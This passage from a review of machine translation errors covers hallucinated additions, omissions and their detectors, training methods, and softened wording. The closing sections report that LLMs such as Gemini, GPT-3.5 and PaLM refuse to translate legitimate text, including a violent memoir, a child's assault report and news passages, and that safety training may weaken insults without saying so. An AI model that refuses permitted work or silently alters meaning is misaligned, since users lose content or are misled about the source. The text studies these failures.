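Scarce training text has a much larger effect. Guerreiro and colleagues had the M2M models translate Wikipedia sentences between English and 32 other languages. The largest model produced no hallucinations in the high-resource directions, but its rate averaged 0.034% in the medium-resource group and 11.2% in the low-resource group. The low-resource median was only 2.2%, so a few languages with very high rates pulled the average up. The medium-sized model hallucinated more often when translating out of English (4.1%) than into it (2.3%). Hallucination rates were not consistently higher for medical text than for Wikipedia.

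The gap between languages has not closed since M2M-100 appeared in 2020. Bansal and colleagues had four people compare 42 of Gemini's Dinka-to-English translations with the human English versions. The evaluators gave between 38% and 60% of the translations the lowest grade, which covers incomprehensible output and misleading mistranslations as well as hallucinations. For Hindi, the figure was between 0% and 2.4%.

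Unusual input raises the risk of hallucination even in languages with plenty of training text. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, looked for triggers in English news sentences. Hallucinations were more likely with quotation marks in Chinese, Czech and Russian, with words in capitals in Czech and Russian, and with web addresses only in Chinese. They found no significant trigger for German or Icelandic. They also report that different sentences cause failures in different languages. Of the 2,178 sentences that failed in Chinese and the 202 that failed in Czech, only 17 failed in both. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about one, so some sentences seem risky in more than one language.

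Wu and colleagues found the most hallucinations in very short texts and a rising rate in long ones. They suggest that short texts give a model too little context and that it loses track of the source in long ones, but they did not test either explanation.

An early mistake can also spoil the rest of a sentence, because the decoder is trained to continue correct human translations but in use has to continue its own output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations* cites earlier work in which a training method designed to reduce exposure bias also made hallucinations less frequent.

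The same study tested the "low source contribution" hypothesis on real output and found it wrong, at least for the system tested. The researchers damaged English sentences by misspelling words, changing capitals or inserting a stray word. They kept 2,200 cases in which a good Chinese translation had turned into a hallucination. The source as a whole contributed slightly more to the hallucinations than to the good translations. But most of that contribution came from a few words, mainly near the start of the sentence, and the pattern hardly changed from one generation step to the next, as the competing explanation predicts.

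Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that models rely less on the source in low-resource languages. Their evidence is partly circular, because one of their two detectors flags translations to which the source contributed little. Their result for SMaLL100, a small model trained to imitate the largest M2M model, is a more useful clue. SMaLL100 hallucinated in 2.4% of low-resource translations, compared with 11.2% for the larger model. Its decoder is much shallower, which may make it depend more on the encoder's representation of the source. But its developers also gave every language pair equal weight in training, so it is unclear which change helped.

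LLMs can fail even earlier, by never starting to translate. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with a tool that splits a network's activity into thousands of features. They narrowed these down to 45 that are active in most translation prompts and push the network in almost the same direction. Switching off such features in one late layer raised the share of unfaithful output by 48 percentage points. For English to Chinese, doubling the strength of a single feature lowered the share from 19% to 10%. The researchers counted empty output, refusals and text in the wrong language as unfaithful, so these features explain gross failures better than small additions such as an extra adjective.

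### Natural rates and rates on selected items

Published hallucination rates for LLMs run from a few hundredths of a percent to more than 80%, mostly because researchers chose their test sentences differently. Some rates are natural, meaning that nobody selected the text for difficulty, while others come from sentences that researchers kept because systems had already failed on them. Wu and colleagues' 2025 study reports both kinds.

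The researchers drew 370,000 English sentences at random for each of 11 target languages, all with plenty of training text, for a total of 4.07 million. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max translated every sentence. Three other LLMs then judged each translation, and the researchers kept those that at least two judges flagged as containing a hallucination. Five professional linguists checked and classified these cases, and the 5,435 that passed became a public test set called HalloMTBench.

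The natural rate follows from these numbers:

4,070,000 sentences × 4 models = 16,280,000 translations

5,435 ÷ 16,280,000 ≈ 0.033%, or about one in 3,000

The rate differed widely by language. Portuguese had 1,025 confirmed cases, or about 0.07% of its translations, while Chinese had 51, or about 0.003%. But when Tang and colleagues tested a different LLM, Chinese had by far the highest rate of their five target languages, at 0.46%.

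The 0.033% covers four kinds of failure: text left untranslated, text in the wrong language, repetition and "extraneous addition". Only the last is invented content that reads normally, and its share varies by model. It made up 69% of Qwen3-Max's hallucinations, while about two thirds of those from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were in the wrong language. If an English speaker's message to a Japanese reader came out in Chinese, the reader would notice, though the sender might not.

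The judges' instructions also define an addition as specific factual information, so "breathtaking" would not qualify. The count excludes ordinary mistranslations and omissions too, and in some material omissions are a larger problem than additions. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) audited LLM translations of Pali texts into English, concentrating on those with high "drift", and found 48 omissions or truncations and 13 additions or hallucinations among Grok 4.3's major errors. One in 3,000 is therefore a reasonable estimate for blatant failures by those four models in well-resourced languages, but a poor one for changes of meaning in general.

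Wu and colleagues then had 17 LLMs translate the HalloMTBench sentences. GPT-4o mini did best, with hallucinations in 33.19% of its translations, and Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small translation model from ByteDance, did worst, with 83.99%. Even the best score is about a thousand times the natural rate, because the benchmark contains only sentences on which other models had already hallucinated.

The retest still shows that the same inputs tend to cause trouble for many LLMs, because most of the 17 models had played no part in choosing the sentences and they failed on at least a third of them. LLMs had failure rates close to zero on older test sets that researchers had built from the failures of NMT systems, which suggests that sentences that are difficult for one kind of system may be easy for another.

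The exact percentages may be unreliable because only the LLM judges scored the retest. Wu and colleagues report that the judges agreed with the linguists in 93.7% of cases for additions and nearly 100% for the other types. But they checked this only on the 5,435 confirmed cases, which the same three judges had helped select, so they could not measure how often the judges mark a faithful translation as wrong. All three judges were also among the 17 models tested, and two of them, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ranked just behind the top model.

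Reports of the results tend to leave out how the sentences were selected. Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* gives "hallucination rates ranging from 33% to nearly 60%". It calls the benchmark a stress test, but does not mention that an LLM had already failed on every sentence in it. Readers could easily conclude that at least one in three ordinary translations contains a hallucination. The upper figure comes from Wu and colleagues' paper, which gives a range of 33% to nearly 58% before discussing the model at 84%. Slator also wrongly says that the benchmark's categories include omitted content.

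Wu and colleagues also found that the hallucination rate in the original, unselected text varied with length. It peaked at about 0.24% for texts of fewer than 50 characters, a range that often includes button labels, headlines and chat messages. It was lowest between 100 and 499 characters and rose again after that. The 0.24% is a natural rate, like the 0.033%, but is about seven times as high because it covers only the length at which the models did worst. Part of the gap could also come from cases that the linguists later rejected, since Wu and colleagues do not state whether they counted those.

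| Study | Systems | Sentences | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Largest M2M-100 model | Unselected, from Wikipedia | Loops and text detached from the source | 0% (high-resource) to 11.2% (low-resource) |
| Tang and colleagues | ALMA-7B-R, an LLM specialized in translation | Unselected, from news | Very low similarity to the source | 0.127% |
| Wu and colleagues | Four commercial LLMs | Unselected | Four types, confirmed by linguists | 0.033% |
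| *Finding the Translation Switch* | Gemma 2 2B | Standard test texts | Anything an LLM judged unfaithful | 19% to 42%, by language |
| Wu and colleagues | 17 LLMs | Only sentences on which an LLM had failed | Four types, judged by LLMs | 33% to 84% |

The figures for Gemma 2 2B show that other factors matter besides how the sentences are selected. These sentences had not been selected for earlier system failures, but the model was very small and the definition of a hallucination was very broad.

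### Detecting additions of one or two words

These rates provide little information about additions like "North Korea's". Vasileva and Sim came across such cases among translations that their company's quality estimation software had rated "good" but people had rated only "adequate". The software scores a translation without comparing it to a human one, and it had missed fluent extra words in some of these texts.

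They tried two detectors. One was the quality estimation model itself, with extra training on artificial examples of added content. The other, CheckAlign, looks for words without a counterpart. It works in three steps:

1. An alignment program links each word of the translation to the source words that it appears to translate.
2. CheckAlign goes through the translation and notes every word that has no link.
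3. If two or more such words stand side by side, it raises an alarm.

CheckAlign detected large additions well. On texts from the 2024 WMT competition, it found all 54 outputs with added content, most of which were refusals or comments on the translation, and 89% of its alarms were correct. The task was fairly easy, however, because Vasileva and Sim used only translations with very low or perfect scores.

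For small additions, they used 197 English-to-Italian segments that LLMs had translated in 2023 and translators had commented on. Twenty-two contained an addition.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Segments with an addition (22) | 17 | 5 |
| Segments without one (175) | 59 | 116 |

CheckAlign caught 77% of the real additions (its recall), but only 22% of its alarms were right (its precision). The quality estimation model raised no false alarms but caught only four of the 22 real additions.

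Vasileva and Sim attribute CheckAlign's five misses to additions of a single word, such as "breathtaking". Lowering the limit from two unlinked words to one would catch more of them but raise too many false alarms, because good translations contain many single words without an exact counterpart.

Some false alarms come from faithful translations that explain a source term. In output from newer LLMs, "Biden's DOJ" became *il Dipartimento di Giustizia di Biden*, which spells out "Department of Justice". "NSW" became "New South Wales", and "A&E", the British term for a hospital emergency department, became *pronto soccorso*. These are examples of explicitation, because each translation states what the source term already means. CheckAlign cannot distinguish them from "North Korea's", because in both cases it finds only a run of unlinked words.

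Yet explicitation accounted for only three of the 59 false alarms in the test. Many of the others arose because the alignment program failed to link corresponding words. In one sentence, for example, it did not link "get" to its Italian translation, *avranno a disposizione* ("will have at their disposal"). Better alignment would therefore remove more false alarms than a better understanding of explicitation would. A few cases were hard even for people to judge. One translation turned "keeping our fingers crossed" into the Italian for "keeping our fingers crossed and hoping". The English idiom already implies hope, so the extra verb adds emphasis but no new information.

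The false alarms would be a bigger problem in everyday use, where additions are rarer than in this test. Suppose one segment in 100 contains a small addition and CheckAlign performs as it did here. In 10,000 segments, it would catch 77 of the 100 additions and raise about 3,340 false alarms, so a reviewer would have to check about 44 alarms to find one real addition. The test's own rate of 22 in 197 doesn't show how common additions are in everyday use, because segments were chosen for the test based on the translators' comments.

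### Training models against hallucination

It would be better to stop additions before they occur. Tang and colleagues tried this with ALMA-7B-R, an LLM already specialized in translation, by training it on its own failures. They began by having it translate between 2 and 10 million English news sentences into each of five languages. BLASER 2.0-QE, a program that compares meaning across languages, then gave every translation a score B from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (same meaning). The researchers converted this into a hallucination score:

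H = 1 − B / 5

A translation counted as a hallucination if H was at least 0.5, which means a B of 2.5 or less. Native speakers checked the flagged translations and confirmed severe errors in 97% of the Chinese cases and 87% of the German ones.

For each failure, the model then produced 40 new translations of the same sentence, and another similarity program, LaBSE, picked the best. If that translation scored below the threshold, the researchers kept the pair. Nearly every failure had a usable alternative, so the model could usually translate the sentence but had gone wrong on that attempt.

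The last step was to train the model to prefer the good translation to the bad one. For a source x, the training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = −log P(good | x) − log σ( β × log [ P(good | x) / P(bad | x) ] )

P is the probability that the model gives to a translation, σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The first term falls as the good translation becomes more likely. The second falls as the good translation pulls ahead of the bad one. (The researchers also gave more weight to pairs with a larger difference in quality.)

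Both terms are necessary. Suppose the good translation starts with a probability of 0.2 and the bad one with 0.1, and training lowers them to 0.002 and 0.0001. The ratio rises from 2 to 20, which satisfies the second term, but the good translation becomes a hundred times less likely. This may be what happened when Tang and colleagues used the second term alone. The average hallucination rate rose from 0.127% to 3.6%, almost entirely because of 83,836 hallucinations in Russian. The first term alone lowered the rate to 0.078%, and both together lowered it to 0.005%.

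The final model also trained on ordinary examples of better and worse translations, to protect its general quality. The table shows how many hallucinations it produced when translating a new set of just under half a million sentences into each language.

| Target language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 179 | 4 |
| German | 39 | 1 |
| Icelandic | 388 | 35 |
| Russian | 196 | 0 |
| Chinese | 2,192 | 80 |
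| Average | 599 | 24 |

The additional training reduced the average hallucination rate by 96% in the five languages it covered, with almost no loss on automatic measures of general quality. It also reduced the rate by an average of 89% in French, Italian and Spanish, which it had not covered. For comparison, NLLB-3.3B, an older NMT system, hallucinated in 1.7% of translations into the original five languages.

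The training mostly removed failures that readers can see for themselves. Depending on the language, between 58% and 86% of the original hallucinations were repetitions. The reduction was also smaller when the researchers lowered the threshold to include milder errors, at 87% for a threshold of 0.45 and 75% for 0.4. Errors of one or two words probably score well below 0.4, since a sentence with "North Korea's" in place of "its" is still very close in meaning to the original. Vasileva and Sim found that LaBSE, the program that picked the good translations, was inadequate for detecting short additions that stay on topic. A preferred translation could therefore contain such an addition, and the training would then reinforce it.

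Tang and colleagues also used BLASER both to choose the training examples and to measure the main results, so the model may partly have learned to avoid what BLASER penalizes. They confirmed the improvement with a second detector, but it detects only repetition. They tested only translation out of English, and the method needs a detector that works in the target language, which is hardest to provide for languages like Dinka. The method also requires a very large number of translations because natural hallucinations are so rare. Ten million German translations yielded only 673 to learn from.

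Training a system to avoid small additions would require examples in which someone has marked the exact words that have no basis in the source text. *HalOmi* offers some from an older NMT system. *HAT*, by Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, provides a much larger set of 350,959 annotated samples in 38 language pairs.

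## Omitted content

Omissions are harder to notice than additions because they leave no wrong word for a suspicious reader to question, as an added "breathtaking" would. Only someone who checks that every word in the source has a counterpart in the translation will find them.

Even professionals who can see both texts overlook omissions. Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, cite a Chinese news sentence saying that "at present" about 50 applications had arrived from Russian farming companies. The English version omitted "at present", and none of the three raters marked an accuracy error.

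Raters mark omissions far more often than additions. In news translations by NMT systems from the 2020 WMT competition, they marked omissions in 12% of English–German segments and 24% of Chinese–English ones, compared with 5% and 2% for additions. These errors occurred naturally, but the systems are now six years old, and a lost adverb counts the same as a lost clause.

### Why systems leave things out

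A system that looks for the single most probable translation is biased toward omission, because there is only one way to leave a phrase out and usually several ways to translate it. Suppose a model translating *Il a menti hier soir* has produced "He lied" and gives a probability of 0.25 to stopping there. The remaining 0.75 is split among translations of *hier soir*, including "last night" (0.24), "yesterday evening" (0.22) and several rarer wordings. "He lied" is then the most probable single sentence, even though the model's probabilities favor including the phrase by three to one.

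Long translations are also at a disadvantage because a translation's total probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so each extra word can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Developers often correct for this by averaging over the number of words, which makes long and short candidates comparable but does not check whether a candidate covers the source.

Some systems also reach their output limit before they finish a translation. *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen-2.5, an open LLM from 2024, accepts 131,072 tokens of input but writes at most 8,192. A whole novel may fit into the prompt, but the model cannot translate all of it in a single response.

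Even within that limit, a model can skip sentences. It has no list of the sentences it has already translated, so it must use the source and its own output to determine which sentence comes next. If it resumes one sentence too late, the translation may still read smoothly. This explanation is plausible, but researchers have not demonstrated it.

Qualifiers are easy to lose because the sentence remains grammatical without them. *M2PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) quotes a German instruction to recycle *nur restentleerte Gebinde*, "only completely emptied containers". The translation LLM GemmaX2-28-9B translated this as "Please submit emptied containers for recycling", which drops both "only" and "completely".

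A lost "not" does more damage, especially in text such as a dosage instruction, but it is hard to tell how often this happens. *From Outliers to Errors*, the audit of Pali translations, found 169 major errors, 18 of which concerned negation. That category covers any reversal of meaning, so the count does not show how many negations were omitted.

Models may also learn to leave things out from human translators, who often trim repetition and awkward phrasing. *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (Wu, Nagata and colleagues, 2024) compared human, ChatGPT and commercial machine translations of the same sentences, using software to count the source words that had a counterpart in each. The human translation often had the lowest count. Some translators may have left out things that mattered, while others may have rephrased so freely that the software found no match. A model trained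 on their work could learn to do both.

### Harmless omissions and lost content

Under the test for legitimate changes, an omission is harmless if the target still implies what the source stated. Two examples from Vamvas and Sennrich's data show the difference:

| Source | Translation | Missing | Is it still implied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The automaker will report its deliveries "in the next few days" | *in den nächsten Tagen* ("in the next days") | few | Yes |
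| "At present", about 50 applications have arrived (Chinese) | About 50 applications have been received | at present | Only in part |

German readers understand *in den nächsten Tagen* as a handful of days, so translating "few" would add nothing. In the second example, "at present" shows that 50 is an interim count. The translation's "have been received" covers the time up to now, but without "at present", a reader could take 50 for the final count. The linguist who reviewed each case for the study called the first translation acceptable and the second bad.

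Other cases are less clear. The headline "UK's medical drug supply still uncertain in no-deal Brexit" was translated into a German sentence about *die medizinische Versorgung*, or medical care in general. The reviewer judged the missing information trivial or easy to infer. That seems generous, since someone who sees only the headline could think hospitals were at risk. Reviewers who judged the same items agreed moderately on whether the translation was bad. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.54 for English–German and 0.45 for Chinese–English. They agreed much less about the reason (0.32 and 0.13).

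A translation can omit content by staying close to the source. Pali scriptures abbreviate their many repeated formulas, and practiced readers fill in the gaps from memory. If a translation copies the gaps, English readers miss content that the original readers had. The Pali audit counted 71 errors of this kind, 60 of them minor.

### Finding omissions by deleting parts of the source

Vamvas and Sennrich's method, contrastive conditioning, starts from a simple idea. If a translation leaves out a phrase, it should be a better translation of a source that never contained the phrase. The method works as follows:

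1. A grammar program divides the source into phrases.
2. The software deletes one phrase at a time.
3. An NMT model calculates how probable the existing translation is, first given the full source and then given each shortened one.
4. If a deletion makes the translation more probable, the software reports the deleted phrase as an omission.

The score is the average log-probability of the words in the translation:

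score(y | x) = (1/T) × [log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

Scores are zero or negative, and a score closer to zero means a more probable translation. The table shows the method applied to *Il a menti hier*, again with invented probabilities.

| Translation tested | Source | Probability at each step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| He lied (stop) | *Il a menti hier* | 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | −0.97 |
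| He lied (stop) | *Il a menti* | 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 | −0.24 |
| He lied yesterday (stop) | *Il a menti hier* | 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | −0.21 |
| He lied yesterday (stop) | *Il a menti* | 0.9, 0.6, 0.02, 1 | −1.13 |

Deleting *hier* raises the score of "He lied" because stopping after "lied" is no longer surprising, so the software reports *hier* as omitted. The same deletion lowers the score of "He lied yesterday", so the software reports no omission there. To look for additions, the software swaps the two languages and deletes phrases from the translation.

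The method needs no human translation and no access to the system that produced the text. On the 2020 competition output, it caught 19% of the English–German segments in which raters had marked an omission and 62% of the Chinese–English ones, and about a quarter of its alarms matched the raters' marks. Linguists who examined the exact phrases it had flagged confirmed an omission in 36% of the English–German cases and 14% of the Chinese–English ones. The higher English–German figure suggests that some of the apparent false alarms were omissions the original raters had missed.

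Vamvas and Sennrich trained a detector on artificial omissions, made by deleting phrases from source sentences before translating them. It found 97% of such omissions in new English–German test sentences, but only 6% of real omissions. Detectors that do well on artificial omissions may therefore fail in practice.

Contrastive conditioning can also miss omitted negation, because it deletes only phrases that contain a noun, main verb, adjective, number, adverb or interjection. The grammar scheme it uses classes the English "not" as a particle, so the software never tests whether "not" alone was omitted. Other detectors look directly for source words that have no counterpart in the translation. Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2024) do this in *OTTAWA*, which they tested on *HalOmi*'s omission annotations.

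### Omissions in long documents

Researchers broadly agree that LLMs skip material when they translate a long document in one go. *Beyond the Sentence* (2025), a survey, lists untranslated sentences among the main problems with this approach. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), a study of literary translation, reports significant omissions in long inputs, such as those above 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 English words). Neither paper gives a rate for these omissions.

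Hu, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025), in *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents*, used length as a clue to omitted content. They tested three small LLMs from 2024 on the texts of that year's WMT competition. In the ten longest documents, translations made in a single pass were clearly shorter than the human versions. This result does not describe documents of ordinary length.

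Length is also an unreliable sign of omission, because wordiness elsewhere in a translation can mask a missing sentence. In the Pali audit, Grok 4.3's translations were on average 6% longer than the human ones, yet Grok accounted for 48 of the 52 major omissions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations were 6% shorter and had few major omissions.

In the audit, each model translated 1,700 passages, with a median length of 34 words, in batches of about 3,000 tokens. Grok had 48 major omissions, a rate of 2.8%, while the other three models together had four in 5,100 passages, or less than 0.1%. Both rates are probably too low, because LLM judges examined only the translations that differed most from three human versions. The researchers had also removed highly repetitive passages, where models may be more likely to skip text.

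*Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2026) provides the most direct count of omissions. The researchers used translations from the 2024 competition, in which professionals had marked the omitted words. The texts had not been selected for having omissions. Omissions covered 0.2% of the characters in one language pair and 1.1% in the other. In a 5,000-character article, 0.2% is ten characters, enough for both "not" and "only". However, the researchers assembled these documents from separately annotated segments, so the figures are a poor guide to how much a model omits when it translates a long text in one pass.

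Wang, Ding and colleagues built SEGALE to check translations of whole books. The program splits the source and the translation into sentences, matches them, and counts the sentences left unmatched. The researchers found that unmatched sentences increase sharply as the input gets longer, and that many open LLMs cannot properly translate texts as long as their developers say they can process. The count includes invented sentences as well as missing ones. It probably understates omissions, since SEGALE reported only 5.8% of sentences as unmatched when the researchers had deleted 10% from test translations.

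Standard checks do worse. In the same study, scores from MetricX-24, a widely used automatic metric, changed little when one or two sentences were deleted. *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) reports that LLM evaluators mark fewer errors when they read a whole document than when they check it piece by piece, but notes that an evaluator checking one translated sentence at a time cannot penalize a missing sentence. Asking an LLM to match up the words of entire documents does not work well either. In Wastl and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4-mini did this passably for sentences in some language pairs but failed almost completely on documents.

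The simplest remedy is to translate each paragraph separately. Hu and colleagues found that this reduced the gap in length. A paragraph translated alone can lose the context needed to choose the right pronoun or level of formality, so they first gave the model the whole document and then asked for one paragraph at a time, with the earlier ones still available. For all three models, this produced more word overlap with human translations than a single pass did. A model can still drop a qualifier within a paragraph.

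### Training models to cover the source

Other researchers have tried to reduce omissions by changing how models are trained. Wu, Nagata and colleagues gave each candidate translation a coverage score, the percentage of source words with a counterpart in it. They then trained ALMA-13B, an LLM specialized in translation, to prefer the candidate with the highest coverage to the one with the lowest. They had to filter out candidates that copied the source, because copied words match the source perfectly and inflate the score.

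To test the result, the researchers took the 100 Chinese–English sentences on which the original model had scored worst. Three bilingual volunteers, who did not know which model had produced each translation, found no omission in 56% of the original translations and 80% of the new ones. Part of that gain may come from how the sentences were selected, since almost any second system would improve on sentences chosen because the first had failed. Across the full test set, one automatic measure of quality rose slightly and another, COMET, fell slightly. Rewarding a model for giving every word a counterpart may also push it toward literal translation, and would penalize the German version that rightly left out "few".

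Wang, Xu and colleagues introduced M2PO in October 2025 to avoid that trade-off. For each source sentence, the base model and GPT-4o mini write four translations each. A quality estimation program scores all eight from 0 to 100. An LLM then judges how fully each one matches the source. The software multiplies the quality score by 1.0 for a full match, 0.7 or 0.3 for a partial match and 0.1 for no match.

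The recycling instruction shows why the multiplication helps and where it falls short:

| Translation | Quality score | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please submit emptied containers for recycling. | 69.38 | 0.7 | 48.57 |
| Please only contribute emptied containers to recycling. | 45.48 | 1.0 | 45.48 |

The quality program scored the first version much higher, which reads better but lacks "only". The penalty cut that version's lead from 24 points to three. The LLM judge also wrongly called the second version a full match, although it lacks "completely".

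M2PO combines this score with the model's own confidence in each translation, and gives that confidence more weight as training proceeds. It then pairs the best candidate with the worst, the second best with the second worst and so on, so that the model also learns from translations with small faults. It trains on each pair with the formula that Tang and colleagues used against hallucinations. After training, the model translated the instruction as "Please only submit completely emptied containers to recycling", which keeps both qualifiers.

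Translation quality did not fall overall. On texts from the 2023 WMT competition, GemmaX2-28-9B's coverage score rose from 96.1 to 97.9, and its score on XCOMET, an automatic quality measure, rose from 87.2 to 89.7. Human evaluators compared translations of 450 sentences, a sample chosen to include many difficult ones. They rated 89% of the new translations as full matches, up from 73%, and their average quality rating rose from 3.5 to 4.4 out of 5. When the researchers made the penalty stricter and gave no credit to partial matches, coverage barely changed but XCOMET fell to 89.0.

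M2PO's coverage score comes from an LLM that checks for omissions and hallucinations together, so the gain does not show how much omission alone declined. The training also used texts of at most 512 tokens, and it is not yet known whether a model trained this way would skip fewer sentences in a long document.

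## Softened wording, filtered words and refusals to translate

A translation can cover everything in the source and still weaken it. *Ce salaud m'a menti* means "That bastard lied to me". If it becomes "That man lied to me", the reader learns what happened but not how angry the speaker was. People often put such changes down to AI censorship, but similar losses can come about in four ways:

| What happened | Possible output | Can the reader tell? |
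|---|---|---|
| A filter that the user or operator can set | That [deleted] lied to me. | Only if the filter leaves a mark |
| A refusal | An apology, or nothing at all | Usually, but a gap in a long document is easy to miss |
| Unannounced weakening, because the model avoids offensive words | That man lied to me. | No |
| Ordinary loss, because the model picks a common word | That man lied to me. | No |

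Microsoft's Translator service has a filter that lets developers keep, mark or delete profanity in the translation. Google also lets developers adjust a filter on its Gemini models, but that filter blocks the whole request, so the user loses a sentence rather than a word. In both cases, someone has chosen the setting and can tell readers about it. Weakening and ordinary loss are harder to deal with, because the output looks the same whether the model avoided the insult or just used a more common word.

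### How safety training could affect a translation

Developers usually train an LLM first to predict text from a huge collection that includes plenty of swearing. People or other models then compare its answers, and the developers adjust it to make the preferred ones more likely. Answers with slurs or threats tend to lose these comparisons, so the model becomes less likely to write them.

That is the aim when the model speaks for itself in a chat, but in a translation the offensive words belong to someone else. Linguists distinguish using a word from mentioning it. A witness who repeats a threat in court, for example, is only mentioning it. Tekgürler (2025), in *LLMs for Translation*, calls it debatable whether translating a word only mentions it, but argues that translating and mentioning have much in common. Software has great difficulty telling use from mention, and training that penalizes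 a slur in one setting may make the model less likely to produce it in the other.

Suppose a model gives the probabilities in the second column to its translation of *salaud*, and safety training cuts the weight of "bastard" to a quarter. (The numbers are invented.) The probabilities must still add up to 1, so the other words gain:

| Word | Before | After the cut | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| bastard | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
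| jerk | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| man | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

A model that always takes the likeliest word now writes "jerk". It has not refused anything, and the sentence reads perfectly well.

A translation model can soften wording even without safety training. Suppose a source word means "beside herself with anger", and the model gives "livid" a probability of 0.25, "furious" 0.24, "enraged" 0.21 and "angry" 0.30. The three strong words total 0.70, but a model that picks the most probable word will choose "angry" because the 0.70 is split among them. The same effect favors omissions, since the probability of including a detail is split among the different ways to word it.

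Yao and Fan, in *An entropy-based study of Simplification in ChatGPT translations*, looked for a related effect in Chinese-to-English translations by people, NMT and ChatGPT. Entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its use over different words:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of the first word, p₂ of the second and so on. A writer who uses "angry", "furious" and "livid" equally often scores 1.58 on those three words, while one who always writes "angry" scores 0. Yao and Fan found simpler vocabulary in political and academic texts, and simpler grammar in fiction as well. These findings are consistent with a loss of intensity but do not prove it, since a writer who always chose "livid" would also score 0.

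*Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, comes closest to an experiment on the effect of training. The researchers tried to find abusive posts in 17 languages by translating them into English and running an English detector on the translations. One of their translators, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small general-purpose LLM from 2024, refused to translate some of the posts. After the researchers trained it further on translation examples, it refused less often in every language. Annotators checked a sample of posts that software had flagged as refused by the original model, and the retrained model had translated all of them. The software sometimes flagged outputs that were not refusals. In the sample, its flags were correct for all the Thai and German outputs but for only 40% of the Levantine Arabic ones.

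Since the posts stayed the same and both versions started from the same model, the extra training must account for most of the difference. It may have weakened the earlier safety training, or it may have taught the model to treat any input as something to translate. A direct test would compare a model before and after safety training on the same insults and count softened words as well as refusals. *Translate, then Detect* did neither, so the claim that safety training causes models to soften wording without saying so is still an inference.

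### How often systems refuse

Refusals are easier to count than weakened words, but the rates depend heavily on the text.

| Study | System | Text | Left untranslated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kot and colleagues | GPT-3.5, March 2024 | 997 general sentences, 20 language directions | 0.55% |
| Kot and colleagues | PaLM-2, March 2024 | The same | 0.12% |
| Tekgürler | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 755 Ottoman Turkish sentences from a war captive's memoir | 23% |
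| Tekgürler | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,699 sentences from a German version of the memoir | 19% |

Kot, Koszowski and colleagues (2025), in *MultiSlav*, came across refusals while comparing translation systems on English and four Slavic languages. GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 109 of 19,940 translations and PaLM-2, an older Google model, for 23, while Google Translate skipped none. These are natural rates, because nobody had chosen the sentences for being offensive. The researchers read all the refused cases and found that they touched on racial stereotypes, sex, killing, drugs or explosives. Each sentence was translated in 20 directions, so GPT-3.5's 109 blanks could come from as few as six sentences.

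The target language also affected filtering. The English sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" could be translated into Polish but triggered the content filter for Czech. A news agency that publishes in both languages could therefore lose a sentence from only one edition.

Tekgürler's rates are far higher because the memoir is full of violence. Its author, Osman Agha, was an Ottoman subject who spent 11 years as a prisoner in Austria after his capture in the wars of the late 17th century. Tekgürler sent the text to Gemini one sentence at a time. The first attempt left 208 of the Ottoman sentences untranslated. A second attempt with the same prompt translated 34 of them, so some of the blocks were partly due to chance. Gemini blocked the German version at a similar rate, so the memoir's content explains the blocks better than the rarity of Ottoman Turkish does.

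Most of these blocks came from Gemini's adjustable filter, a separate program that scores each request for hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexually explicit content. It flagged three quarters of the blocked Ottoman sentences for harassment, often along with another category. In one sentence, a captor beats Osman and sends him to a blacksmith's workshop for shackles. The filter marked it as sexually explicit, probably because *kerhâne*, which meant any workplace in Ottoman, means a brothel in modern Turkish. With the filter off, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge".

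Even with the filter off, Gemini would not translate a passage in which a girl of fifteen climbs into Osman's bed until Tekgürler changed her age to twenty. It also refused a modern Turkish test sentence in which a 15-year-old girl reports that she was sexually assaulted. A company has good reason to block sexual material about children, but here the same rule seems to have blocked a child's report of a crime. Changing the age to get such a report translated would falsify it.

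Tekgürler also points out that a refusal can disappear because programs that translate long documents often skip a sentence that returns an error and carry on with the next. The operator may have a record of the failure, but the reader sees an ordinary omission.

In *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025) describe translating training data into Hindi for an NVIDIA model. They report, without giving a rate, that LLMs often refuse to translate unsafe content and that Google's translation service typically does not, so they sent the unsafe samples, about 5% of the data, to Google. In *More Experiments With LLM Translation*, the GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, asked PaLM to translate the same Chinese news passage 11 times, and PaLM refused six times. GDELT adds in *Discrimination,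 Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation* that refusals fall most heavily on coverage of Islam, indigenous peoples, women's issues and discrimination. This would be a serious bias if true, but GDELT gives no figures for it.

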